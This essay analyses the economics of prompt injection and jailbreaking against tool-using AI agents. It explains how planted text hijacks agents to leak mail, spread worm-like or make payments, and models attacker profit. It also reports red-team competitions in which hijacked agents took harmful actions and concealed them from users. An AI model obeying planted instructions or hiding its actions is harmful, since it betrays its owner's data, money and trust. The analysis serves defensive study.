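# The economics of prompt injection and jailbreaking as AI agents gain access to tools

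## Jailbreaks, prompt injection and what tools change

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, an email account, a payment account or a shell for running commands. A chatbot can tell a user which train to take, but an agent can also buy the ticket. The term has no settled definition, but the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives a similar working description in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*: a system that uses external tools to carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

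People can attack AI systems using only words, mainly through jailbreaking and prompt injection. The economics of these attacks depends on what they cost, what they earn and who bears the loss. An agent that can make payments, send email or run code is worth more to an attacker than a program that can only produce text. Partly for that reason, security teams, including Google's, expect attacks to grow.

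### Who attacks whom

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained or configured it to refuse. The attacker is the user, who wants something the model itself can supply, usually a forbidden answer.

In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker places instructions in content that an agent will read while working for someone else. The attacker usually wants something that belongs to that person, such as private messages or money. He needs no account with the agent's maker and may never learn who the victim is. He plants the instructions in *untrusted content*, which is any text, image or tool output that someone other than the user or the agent's operator could have written. This includes web pages and all email from outside.

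The programmer Simon Willison (2025) gives examples of jailbreaking and prompt injection in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Someone who gets a chatbot to provide a recipe for napalm has jailbroken it, which embarrasses the company that made it. Someone who emails another person's AI assistant, asking it to forward its owner's password-reset messages and then delete them, has attempted a prompt injection, which harms the owner if it works.

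Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Under his definition, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if trusted and untrusted text have been joined. The term is now used more broadly. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, distinguishes *direct* injection, in which the user types the malicious instruction, from *indirect* injection. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same distinction. Direct injection overlaps with jailbreaking. For example, a customer who types a message that overrides a shop's instructions to its own chatbot has arguably done both. From here on, "prompt injection" without an adjective means the indirect kind.

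Willison thinks developers who take prompt injection to be another word for jailbreaking tend to ignore it, because they regard a scandalous answer as the model vendor's problem and not theirs.

### Why planted text works

Ordinary computer programs can take different kinds of input through separate channels, but a language model has only one. The developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and whatever the tools return all go into a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Developers put markers between the parts, but the model still processes and continues them as one text. Wang and colleagues explain the weakness as a competition for attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of its input against each other. In their account, a successful injection draws weight away from the system prompt and towards itself.

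Training can make prompt injection less likely to succeed. Some developers teach their models which instructions take priority when the system prompt conflicts with third-party text. But this training only creates a tendency. As Willison points out, these models do not do exactly the same thing every time, so an agent may ignore a planted instruction once and follow it the next time.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first full statement of the problem for applications connected to outside data. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake's team recognized that once a model retrieves documents, a stranger can instruct it remotely, and they compared processing such documents to running a stranger's code. The attacker can leave text on a public page for a search to find, or email it to a chosen victim.

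The researchers tested prompt injection on mock applications built on OpenAI's models, with tools for search, email, contacts and memory, and on Microsoft's Bing Chat, a real product running on GPT-4. Bing Chat closed the session when a user typed in a jailbreak, but the model complied with similar prompts that arrived through a web page. Prompt injections can therefore use jailbreaking techniques, and the wording of an attack does not always show which kind it is. The mock applications used prepared content and touched no real systems, so they showed that such attacks were possible but not how often they would work against a finished product. One of the team's own tests also gave reason for caution, because an injection aimed at GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code, lost much of its effect inside larger programs.

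The paper also contains an early form of the economic argument, that attackers have a practical incentive to try prompt injection because it takes less technical skill and costs less to run than other attacks on machine-learning systems, and requires almost no knowledge of the model.

### A prank, step by step

Suppose a woman asks her agent to look up a museum's Sunday opening hours and put a visit in her calendar. Suppose also that the museum's web designer, for a joke, has hidden a sentence in the page asking any AI that reads it to write like a pirate. Pranks of this type exist: Google found many harmless ones on the public web, including hidden text that asks assistants to change their tone, and Greshake and colleagues used a pirate accent as the harmless payload in some of their own tests. In the six-step loop by which Wang and colleagues describe an agent's work, the joke would travel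 like this:

1. The agent receives the developer's system prompt and the woman's request, both of which it has reason to trust.
2. Some agents now fetch background from a store of documents. This one has no need to.
3. The model works out what to do next, and concludes that it needs the museum's page.
4. It writes a tool call, which consists of the name of the browser tool and the address of the page.
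5. The browser carries out the call.
6. The text of the page comes back, hidden sentence included, and joins the woman's request in the model's context. The loop begins again.

On the second pass, the model's input contains text from the developer, the woman and the web designer. The model picks out the opening hours and writes a call to the calendar tool. The new entry reads "Museum visit" unless the hidden sentence has had an effect, in which case it begins with "Ahoy". The calendar accepts either entry because the call uses the woman's login.

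Only the "Ahoy" version is a *hijack*, an injection that succeeds in making the agent carry out the attacker's instruction. The hidden sentence by itself is an attempt, and many attempts may sit on the web without hijacking anything. Nobody in the story stole a password or exploited a bug in the browser. If the designer had asked for a copy of the calendar instead of a pirate voice, the request would have passed through the same six steps, but a model might refuse that request even if it would go along with a joke, so the prank's success is only weak evidence that theft would work.

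### What the tools add

A chatbot without tools can do harm only through what it tells people. If jailbroken, it may give dangerous advice to someone who wants it. If it reads a poisoned document, it may mislead the person it is supposed to help. In one of Greshake's demonstrations, planted instructions told Bing Chat to convince the user that he had won a gift card, without specifying how, and the model invented a limited-time offer to hurry him into following a link. At worst, this could lead to a stolen password, but only if the user fell for the fraud.

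An email agent removes that person from the chain. It can read the attacker's message, search the inbox and send what it finds while its owner is asleep. Losing password-reset messages is especially harmful, since they can open the owner's other accounts. The attack can also spread to other people like a computer worm, using English sentences instead of code. In a mock email client that Greshake and colleagues built, the hijacked model read the address book and sent the planted text to the contacts, whose own assistants could then pick it up.

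An attacker who hijacks an agent that can make payments may be able to steal money directly, whereas stolen messages are worth nothing to him until he finds a use or a buyer for them. At worst, the user loses everything the agent has permission to spend. According to a Frontier Model Forum brief, the possible damage grows directly with the trust and permissions the user has granted. In its example, an injection that achieves little against a tightly confined agent could lead to data theft or unauthorised changes if the agent has unrestricted access to files and stored passwords. The injection may cost the attacker no more to write in the second case.

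Researchers' interests have moved in the same direction. Earlier work concentrated on getting models to produce unsafe text, but 30 of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed concerned attacks on the integrity of the system, mainly by hijacking its goals or actions. These figures reflect what academics study, and criminals may have other priorities.

Prompt injection can turn an AI agent into a *confused deputy*, a program that misuses its own authority on another's behalf. Computer scientists named this fault long before language models could use tools. In the textbook case, a compiler (a program that translates code) has permission to write to a system folder, where it keeps its usage statistics. A user who lacks that permission names the billing file in the same folder as the destination for his output, and the compiler overwrites the bills. An email agent can be misused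 in the same way. The sender of a malicious message has no right to see the owner's mail, but the agent does, and the mail server accepts the agent's requests because its login is authorised. An ordinary permission check can establish that the agent may send messages, but not whose instructions it is following. The model cannot reliably establish this either, because all the instructions reach it in one stream.

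For the theft of data in particular, Willison reduced the danger to a combination of three conditions, which he called the "lethal trifecta":

- the agent has access to private data;
- it takes in untrusted content;
- it can communicate with the outside world in a way that could carry the data off.

In Willison's words, an attacker can "easily trick" an agent that meets all three conditions into fetching private data and sending it to the attacker. Removing any one condition blocks this attack. For example, an agent that reads a stranger's email but can write only to approved recipients cannot send the data to the attacker. The last condition, the ability to send data out, is harder to remove than it looks, since an agent can also leak data by loading an image from the attacker's server or by offering its user a link with the stolen text in the address.

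Willison listed 17 products that had been vulnerable to this kind of theft, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in mid-2025. He drew largely on researchers' reports, so the list is a record of weaknesses and offers little evidence of actual losses. The vendors fixed almost all of the faults promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. People who assemble their own agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to a model, do not have that remedy because no single vendor oversees the combination. Even one tool can make theft possible. GitHub's official MCP server could read both private code and public bug reports, which anyone can file, and it could publish changes where outsiders would see them.

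The three conditions are a test for data theft and do not cover every kind of loss. An agent that reads untrusted content and has a spending limit above zero can do damage even without access to secrets.

### How much people now entrust to agents

Consumers began granting these permissions on a large scale in autumn 2026. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September, initially only for subscribers to its $100-a-month plan. On 2 December it extended them to $20-a-month subscribers and to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that Dots can browse, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, depending on which accounts the user connects. Capelouto (2026) reported in *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* that they also work with Slack and Microsoft Teams, workplace chat services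 in which colleagues, and sometimes outsiders, write much of the text. Both Dots and Muse, Meta's rival agent, can reach a user's emails, logins and calendar, according to Parvez (2026) in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*. An ordinary set-up of either could therefore meet all of Willison's conditions.

On Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse within a month and a half, and that about a quarter of them use it on any given day. The daily figure, some 2.5 million, is the better guide to how many agents are active. A few weeks after the launch, The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* had reported, from internal data, that more than 3 million people were giving Muse at least one prompt a week. Muse's power to spend is already in everyday use.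 Shopping is the most common use, and the more than a quarter of users who shop with it spend over $200 per purchase on average.

Brokers have gone further. In late September Robinhood, an American share-trading app, began to offer trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that over 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents through a more technical version launched in May, and that eToro, Public and Coinbase also let customers connect their own agents. Here too, far more customers have access than are known to have taken it up.

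Robinhood limits what a hijacked agent could lose by giving it a separate account that holds only what the customer puts there. If the agent can only trade, a thief could not have it send him the money, but he might profit by making it buy something he owns. The risk then depends largely on whether a person reviews each order. At the May launch, agents could trade and make credit-card purchases without the customer approving every transaction, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*. For the newer trading agents, Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* promises that approvals will be on by default. For the credit card, Robinhood (2026) announced in May that customers could opt in to approving each purchase by hand.

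## Theory: when does an attack on an agent pay?

In April 2026, Google forecast that attempted prompt injections would soon grow in scale and sophistication. *AI threats in the wild* (2026) bases this forecast on the idea that attackers tend to weigh costs against benefits. Prompt injection used to be exotic and difficult, and an AI system that fell for it often could not carry out the harmful instruction reliably. Google's researchers think this could soon change. AI systems have become much more capable, which makes them more valuable targets, and attackers have begun to automate their work with AI agents, which makes attacks cheaper.

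The forecast is about attempted attacks, which can lose money. Whether attacks on agents pay depends on several quantities, some of which may rise while others fall.

### The attacker's profit

Suppose an attacker plants instructions on a web page and waits for agents to read them. His expected profit is:

profit = R × q × p × V × (1 − r) − C − expected penalty

- R is the number of visits that agents make to the planted content.
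- q is the share of those agents that have the tool the attack needs, such as a payment account.
- p is the success rate, here the share of visits by suitable agents that end in a hijack.
- V is the attacker's takings per hijack.
- r is the share of the takings that victims or their banks recover.
- C is the cost of preparing and placing the attack.
- The expected penalty is the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity in money.

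Google's researchers call capable agents more valuable targets, which is mostly a claim about q and V. The effect of capability on p is less clear, because a hijack takes two steps. The model has to accept the planted instruction and then carry it out successfully. If an agent accepts 1% of planted instructions and completes half of those, p is 0.5%. A more capable model will complete more of the instructions it accepts, but its developer may also have trained it to accept fewer.

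The numbers in the following example are illustrative, though the cost of $150 matches the lowest monthly price for prompt injection tools that the email security company Proofpoint found in criminal forums (*Notes from Underground*, July 2026). In the example, agents visit the planted page 100,000 times, and each hijack brings in $200, of which victims recover half. The example leaves out punishment for now.

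| | Few agents can pay | More agents can pay | More can pay, but they resist better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a payment tool (q) | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Success rate (p) | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Expected hijacks | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| Takings after recovery | $500 | $5,000 | $500 |
| Profit | $350 | $4,850 | $350 |
| Break-even success rate | 0.15% | 0.015% | 0.015% |

The last row gives the *break-even success rate*, the value of p at which the attacker's expected takings equal his costs. Setting the profit to zero and solving for p gives:

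break-even p = (C + expected penalty) ÷ (R × q × V × (1 − r))

In the first column, the break-even success rate is $150 divided by $100,000, or 0.15%, so the attacker needs to hijack only three of every 2,000 suitable agents. When ten times as many agents can pay, he needs only three of every 20,000, although neither his text nor the agents' resistance to it has changed. Developers then have to cut the success rate tenfold just to bring his profit back to $350.

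Attacks therefore become more profitable if people give agents the power to pay faster than developers reduce p, even though each agent is safer than before. If developers are faster, the incentive to attack shrinks while the use of agents grows. Success rates and costs vary widely between experiments, and the formula does not predict which outcome will occur.

### Punishment and discovery

The last term of the formula comes from the economist Gary Becker. In an essay that he first published in 1968, *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted 1974), he proposed that economists treat crime like any other choice. A person commits an offence if its expected utility to him exceeds what he could get by spending his time and other resources on something else. If Y is the offender's income from the crime, k his chance of conviction and f the punishment expressed in money, then his expected utility is:

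k × U(Y − f) + (1 − k) × U(Y)

Here U is the value he places on a given sum. For someone who values every dollar equally, the expression simplifies to Y − k × f, where k × f is the expected penalty. Suppose the attacker in the first column faces a 1-in-1,000 chance of a sentence he would pay $100,000 to avoid. His expected penalty is $100, so his profit falls from $350 to $250 and his break-even success rate rises from 0.15% to 0.25%.

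Judges have long held that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. Becker showed that, in his model, this is true only for offenders who like risk. Halving the chance of conviction while doubling the sentence leaves the expected punishment, k × f, unchanged but makes the crime more of a gamble, which appeals to these offenders. He cited studies of seven serious crimes in the United States, which mostly found that certainty deterred more.

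For someone who plants text on a web page, k may be close to zero. He may live in another country, and neither the victim nor the agent needs to know who he is. Cormac Herley, a Microsoft researcher who has written several papers on the economics of online crime, assumes that internet attackers run a negligible risk of arrest and are limited mainly by their costs.

Detection can still hurt an attacker whom nobody arrests. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, modelled a thief who uses one secret flaw against victim after victim until somebody notices how he gets in and the manufacturer repairs it. If each theft has the same prospects, the flaw is worth:

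(chance of success × loot − chance of conviction × fine) ÷ chance that a use exposes the flaw

If a thief earns $100 on average each time he exploits a flaw in an agent, and each use has a 1 in 20 chance of revealing the flaw to defenders, he can expect to use it 20 times and earn $2,000 before they fix it. This assumes he runs no risk of conviction. If defenders become twice as likely to notice each use, his expected earnings fall to $1,000, even though they never catch him and cannot stop thefts that rely on flaws they have not seen.

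The economic model fits prompt injection imperfectly because it assumes that a repair stops the attacker for good. A vendor can block a particular wording, or close the route by which data leaves, as most vendors on Willison's list did. But the language model still reads instructions and data in one stream, so the attacker may be able to return with different text. Quick detection shortens the life of each attack and makes the attacker incur C more often.

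### One attack, many victims

Security engineers sometimes compare the cost of an attack with the value of what the attacker could steal. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) defines a system's *cost to break* as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. A system that costs at least $1,000 to break should be strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants money. But Schechter notes in a footnote that this reasoning fails if the thief can spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

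The footnote describes the normal case for agents. In the worked example, the attack costs $150, and no single victim yields more than $100 after recovery. A user who reasons that her account is not worth a $150 attack is right, but she is still at risk because the attacker spreads the cost over five victims. Schechter and Smith made the same argument about businesses that run the same packaged software, where a thief decides whether to look for a flaw by adding up what he could take from all of them. Many agents likewise run on a few companies' models, and a text that works on one customer's agent has a fair chance of working on another's.

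*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) bases its theory on the difference between scalable and targeted attacks. In a *scalable attack*, reaching twice as many victims doubles the revenue but hardly raises the cost. A targeted attack takes separate effort for each victim, so doubling the number of victims doubles both. Herley's example is a documented spam campaign of 350 million emails that earned about $2,800. If the spammer only broke even, the campaign also cost about $2,800. For the same money, an attacker who spent one hour on each victim, at the minimum wage, could reach 386 people.

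The spammer cannot easily close the gap by personalising his emails. In one experiment that Herley cites, 16% of recipients fell for a generic phishing email (a message that imitates a trusted sender to obtain a password) and 72% fell for a personalised one. But at spam's rates of return, this 4.5-fold improvement is worth having only if it costs less than $0.00002 per recipient. That is too little to pay for any human work, so the scalable attacker has to automate everything.

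A targeted attacker needs victims who are worth much more than the average and whom she can identify. Fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average wealth, so she ignores nearly everyone. Herley thought this explained why so many people neglect basic precautions and come to no harm.

Planted text is a scalable attack in that the page costs the same whether agents visit it a hundred times or a hundred thousand times. Two other costs depend on scale. The attacker has to bring agents to his page, which may mean buying advertisements or improving its search ranking, so C tends to rise with R. He then has to turn what he has stolen into money he can keep. Thieves who empty bank accounts need "mules", people who pass the money on, and mules are scarce.

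Scalable attacks also lower the price of what they steal, because when many criminals steal the same kind of thing, such as bank passwords, there are too few people to cash it all in. If V in the first column of the example fell from $200 to $20, the attacker would lose $100. Each additional victim also increases the risk that somebody discovers the whole operation and recovers everything, which Schechter and Smith included in their model of thieves who rob many systems at once. Fifty payments to the same account are easier for a bank to spot than five. The increase in profit from $350 to $4,850 assumes that r stays at 50% as the thefts multiply, but r may fall.

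### Why scammers filter their victims

Even a spammer's costs begin to rise once somebody answers him. In the fraud known as the Nigerian scam, a stranger offers the victim a share of a fortune and then asks for fees to release it. The first email is almost free, but every reply starts a long correspondence, and most of the people who reply will see through the story before they pay. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treated these people as the scammer's false positives. Let d be the share of people who would eventually pay, G the net gain from each of them, and c the cost of pursuing someone who never pays. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if d × G is greater than (1 − d) × c, which means:

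d > c ÷ (G + c)

If one person in a hundred would pay a scammer, targeting everyone is profitable only if the gain from a victim exceeds 99 times the cost of a failure. In a catalogue of scam emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria, which many people already associated with fraud. Herley's "Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?" argues that the absurd story puts off everybody who would have become suspicious later, leaving the scammer with the few who are worth his time.

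The implication for agents depends on how much of the crime the agent completes. If a hijacked agent sends money directly, the attacker does no work on the agents that ignore him. His c is zero, so he has no reason to filter, and he makes a profit as long as enough agents obey to cover the fixed cost. If the agent delivers only a copy of its owner's mailbox, somebody has to search it for something worth selling. Most mailboxes may contain nothing worth selling, in which case the attacker, like the scammer, bears a cost for many targets that yield nothing.

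Herley also found that attackers do badly when potential victims differ from one another. In one example, he divided a vulnerable population into 20 groups, each of which needed its own kind of attack. The number of people an attacker could profitably exploit fell by a factor of 17, although just as many were vulnerable. This variety may protect people who assemble their own agents from assorted tools. It doesn't protect the users of a product that millions of people run with similar settings, which is one reason to expect attackers to concentrate on the most popular agents.

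An attack that breaks even on average can still lose money. Herley imagined an attacker who spends $20 on each attempt, succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average and gains $20,000 from each success. He has a 37% chance of finding no victim in his first 1,000 attempts. He would then have lost $20,000 without knowing whether he was unlucky or the attack was unprofitable. In the worked example, an attacker at the break-even rate of 0.15% can expect 1.5 hijacks among 1,000 suitable agents. If the agents respond independently and each hijack nets $100, he has a 22% chance of no hijacks and a 56% chance of losing money. Agents that share a model probably do not respond independently, so real results would vary more.

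Attackers may also misjudge the opportunity. Herley calculated that an attacker would earn almost 7,000 times less than he expected if he overestimated the share of profitable victims by a factor of ten and the gain by a factor of five, and believed he could tell good targets from bad 99% of the time when the true figure was 90%. A growing number of injections on the web would therefore not establish that anyone is making money, since it could mean that people believe the attack pays or are trying to find out.

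### When tailoring becomes cheap

A related paper, *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Herley, uses the example of dogs' names to explain why so many possible attacks never happen. Some people use their dog's name as a password, so an attacker who learns it may occasionally get into a bank account. But finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth, so an attack that works on one person can still lose money when tried on everyone.

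Language models change this calculation because they can read a stranger's social media pages for very little money. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argued that attackers have so far had to choose between *breadth*, a crude attack on millions of people, and *depth*, a careful attack on one rich target. A model that can understand whatever it finds on a victim's computer may allow both. Carlini and colleagues expect this to remove a limit that Schechter and Smith described in 2003, that a thief who automates his attack cannot adapt it to get the most out of each victim.

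They tested the idea on half a million emails from about 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional search tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of what it flagged was correct. A language model found over 600 and was right more than 95% of the time. The conventional search cost $1.50 and the model cost between $60 and $100, so the model was more profitable only if a password was worth more than about 40 cents. People sent passwords by email more often in Enron's day, so the totals are less informative than the comparison between the tools.

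In a second test, the researchers looked for blackmail material. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's emails and asked it to describe the people that employee corresponded with. It correctly identified a man who was having an affair with a colleague, which it had to infer from many messages. Searching the whole collection this way would have cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per mailbox. The researchers considered such attacks still too expensive to use widely, but expected this to change as prices fell. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, already identified passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4 had at its launch, for less than a hundredth of the price.

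The most direct evidence on payments came from a simulated attack on a bank's website. Researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to transfer $500 from an account that an attacker had supposedly gained access to. The model went through the site's menus and forms with 11 clicks and seven text entries, which cost about $3. At that price, an attacker who kept the whole sum would profit if one attempt in 150 succeeded. But the bank asked for a second confirmation before it would pay a new recipient, and the researchers entered the model's commands in the browser by hand.

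In all these tests the attacker used the model himself, on data or accounts he had already reached, so none of them was a prompt injection. The results still bear on two terms of the formula. Using a model to read cheaply raises V, because an attacker can find the one valuable message in a stolen mailbox. It also lowers the cost of sorting, which would otherwise force him to filter his victims. Using a model to write cheaply lets him tailor a planted text to a particular company or person without Herley's hour of labour. An attacker can also tolerate mistakes that would make a model useless for honest work. As Carlini and colleagues point out, if 10% of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that does not exist, he loses 10% of his takings.

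### The next-best crime

So far, any profit above zero has been enough to make an attack worthwhile. Under Becker's rule, an offence must also be worth more to the offender than other uses of their time, including other offences. The main objection to Google's forecast is based on this condition.

Proofpoint reported in July 2026 that criminals were attacking AI systems less than many security leaders had expected. Its researchers speculated that criminals have too little reason to change their methods on a large scale because they make their living by deceiving people, which remains highly effective. The researchers expect more criminals to try attacking AI systems as the number of AI applications worth attacking grows.

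Including this objection in the formula raises the break-even success rate. If the attacker could use the same month to earn an illustrative $2,000 profit from ordinary phishing, a prompt injection that earns him $350 is a poor choice. He will switch only if his takings after recovery exceed $2,150. When 1% of visiting agents can pay, that requires a success rate of 2.15%, about 14 times the earlier break-even figure. At a constant success rate of 0.5%, he switches once the share of agents that can pay passes 4.3%. Attacks on agents could therefore be profitable but rare for a long time, then increase quickly when a modest rise in adoption makes them more profitable than phishing.

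AI agents will probably make the old frauds cheaper too, which helps Proofpoint's side of the argument. Consider a scam that gains $2,000 from each victim and costs $20 in labour for each person who replies but never pays. By Herley's condition, the scammer can afford to answer everyone who replies only if about 1% of them will pay. If an AI agent handles the correspondence for $1, he can afford it when one in 2,000 will pay. He then no longer needs an absurd story to drive away doubters, and deceiving people becomes more profitable. Google's point that automation lowers the cost of attack applies equally to this scammer and to an attacker who plants text for agents. Automation therefore favours prompt injection only if it cuts the cost of prompt injection more than the cost of other attacks. The stronger part of Google's case is the growth in what agents can do, since that raises the return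 on attacking agents in particular.

The reply is stronger if the agent itself is defrauded. A criminal who runs a fake shop needs no hidden instructions if a shopping agent believes his prices and pays. He keeps his old skills and gains a new kind of customer, so he gives up little by switching. Such a fraud would fall outside the definition of prompt injection, though the agent's owner would lose the same money.

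The objection also assumes that criminals have to choose between phishing and attacking agents. One of the tools that Proofpoint saw advertised writes an email with an ordinary message for the recipient and hidden text for any AI assistant that processes it. A phisher who adds such text to emails he already sends can keep his phishing income, so he needs only enough hijacks to cover the price of the tool. His main risk is that the hidden text makes filters more likely to block the emails. If filters then stopped a tenth of his phishing, he would lose $200 of his $2,000, which two hijacks at $100 each would replace. Proofpoint described these tools as experimental and had not seen the email technique in regular use, but they show how attacks on agents might spread even if criminals keep phishing.

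### The sellers' dilemma

Proofpoint's objection concerns criminals who already earn a good income from fraud. It applies less to a shopkeeper who wants an AI assistant to recommend his products. He would otherwise have to pay for advertising, and he may not regard a few lines of hidden text as a crime. His buyers receive a real product and rarely ask for their money back, so r is low, and the expected penalty may be close to zero.

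*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) studied what happens when many sellers think this way. It used the term *preference manipulation attack* for a seller writing text on their own page that leads a model to favour their product or avoid a competitor's. The text may be a hidden instruction, which makes it a prompt injection, or just an exaggerated claim.

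The result is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each party does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if nobody had. The table ranks the outcomes for one seller by how often the assistant recommends that seller.

| | No rival manipulates | All rivals manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| He manipulates | Best | Third |
| He stays honest | Second | Worst |

In either column, the seller does better in the top row than in the bottom row. When every seller therefore chooses the top row, each gets its third-best outcome, although all of them could have had their second-best. Their customers also lose, because the recommendations no longer reflect product quality.

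In early 2024, Nestaas and colleagues built web pages for invented products, asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot and Perplexity to recommend one of four competing listings, and varied how many of the four pages contained an attack. However many pages already contained one, an honest seller could get recommended more often by adding an attack too, but the sellers as a group did worse than when all were honest. On Perplexity, which was running Claude 3 Opus, the model often refused to recommend anything when several pages contained attacks.

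A single attacker could gain a lot. When two similar invented cameras competed, Bing was 2.5 times as likely to recommend the manipulated one. When invented cameras competed against real ones from makers such as Nikon and Fujifilm, a few hidden words made up for their lack of a reputation, raising their recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the real cameras' 57.9%.

These rates overstate what an unknown seller could have achieved on the open web. The researchers' pages ranked too low for an ordinary search to find, so the researchers told the assistants to look on the site that hosted them. A real seller would have had to reach the top results by conventional means first. The researchers also ran a partial check without that help. They wrote on their laboratory's GitHub page, which already ranked highly, that GitHub was the only reliable source about their work, and several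 assistants repeated the claim.

Sellers could escape the dilemma if a search company reliably punished manipulation, because honesty would then be more profitable. The experiments suggest two difficulties. First, manipulation is hard to distinguish from ordinary marketing, since sellers are commonly advised to use phrases people search for, such as "the best and cheapest smartphone". Second, a seller can put the text on a page with no visible link to him. Text on such outside pages worked on Bing in at most 25% of trials, compared with 95% to 100% for text on the seller's own page, but in 80% of the successful cases Bing did not mention the outside page. A seller could therefore deny involvement, and if the company punished whoever benefited, his rivals could frame him.

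## Experiments on what an attack costs and how often it works

Only criminals and their victims know most of the quantities that determine whether an attack on an agent pays. But researchers can measure the success rate p and part of the cost C by staging their own attacks. Some offer volunteers prizes for working attacks, and others write programs to search for them.

### Two public competitions

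The security company Gray Swan has held two large competitions in which members of the public attacked agents in simulated settings. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, sponsored both alongside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which supplied some of the targets.

In the first competition, held in March and April 2025, participants tried to make agents break the rules of their deployment, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. They could attack as the agent's user or plant text in the data it read. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports the results. The second competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026), allowed only planted text. Participants usually had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and then give its user an answer that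 showed no sign of it.

| | 2025 competition | 2026 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Success rate per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Share of scenarios in which a model failed at least once | 100% for every model | 35% to 100%, depending on the model |
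| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per success | $2.77 | $4.63 |

Attacks can succeed in many scenarios even when few attempts succeed. In 2025 about one attempt in 29 succeeded, but every model failed at least once in every scenario. In 2026, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in all 37 scenarios.

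The similar overall rates of 3.4% and 3.2% don't show that agents made no progress between the competitions, because the second used newer models, required concealment and excluded attacks by the user. The last change matters because planted text worked much more often than direct attacks in 2025. Zou and colleagues found that planted text succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, in which a participant could send several messages, while direct attacks succeeded in 5.7%. The gap was wider for forbidden actions than for forbidden disclosures or answers, at 36.8% against 4.2%. The two routes were not tested on quite the same kinds of rule-breaking, so the route may not explain the whole difference.

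About 16% of attempts got Gemini 2.5 Pro to take the harmful action, and in roughly half of those cases its answer also hid what it had done. An attacker who wants to read someone's mail for months needs that concealment. It is unnecessary for a thief who needs only one irreversible payment, so his success rate would be nearly double the rate for attacks that must stay hidden.

The prize money per success understates what an attack would cost a criminal, who would also have to pay the people he hired for their failed attempts. According to Gray Swan, only 161 people won cash in the 2025 competition, an average of about $1,070 each. The other entrants were unpaid, though perhaps they competed for practice and reputation. The ten best also won fast-tracked job interviews.

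An attacker can, however, reuse a successful attack. Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical texts that together succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who doesn't know which model will read his page therefore has good reason to write for the one that is hardest to attack, and he can spread the cost of that work over all the others.

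The theory leaves open whether more capable models are harder to hijack. Across the 13 models, Dziemian and colleagues found a weak correlation of −0.31 between attackers' success per attempt and the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. With so few models, that could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, the more capable models were harder to hijack, with attacks succeeding 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5. How a developer trains its models seems to matter more than their general ability.

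### Why a hundred attempts are not a hundred chances

An attacker need not stop after one failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance is below 100% because some attackers would succeed two or three times and others not at all. An attacker would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance.

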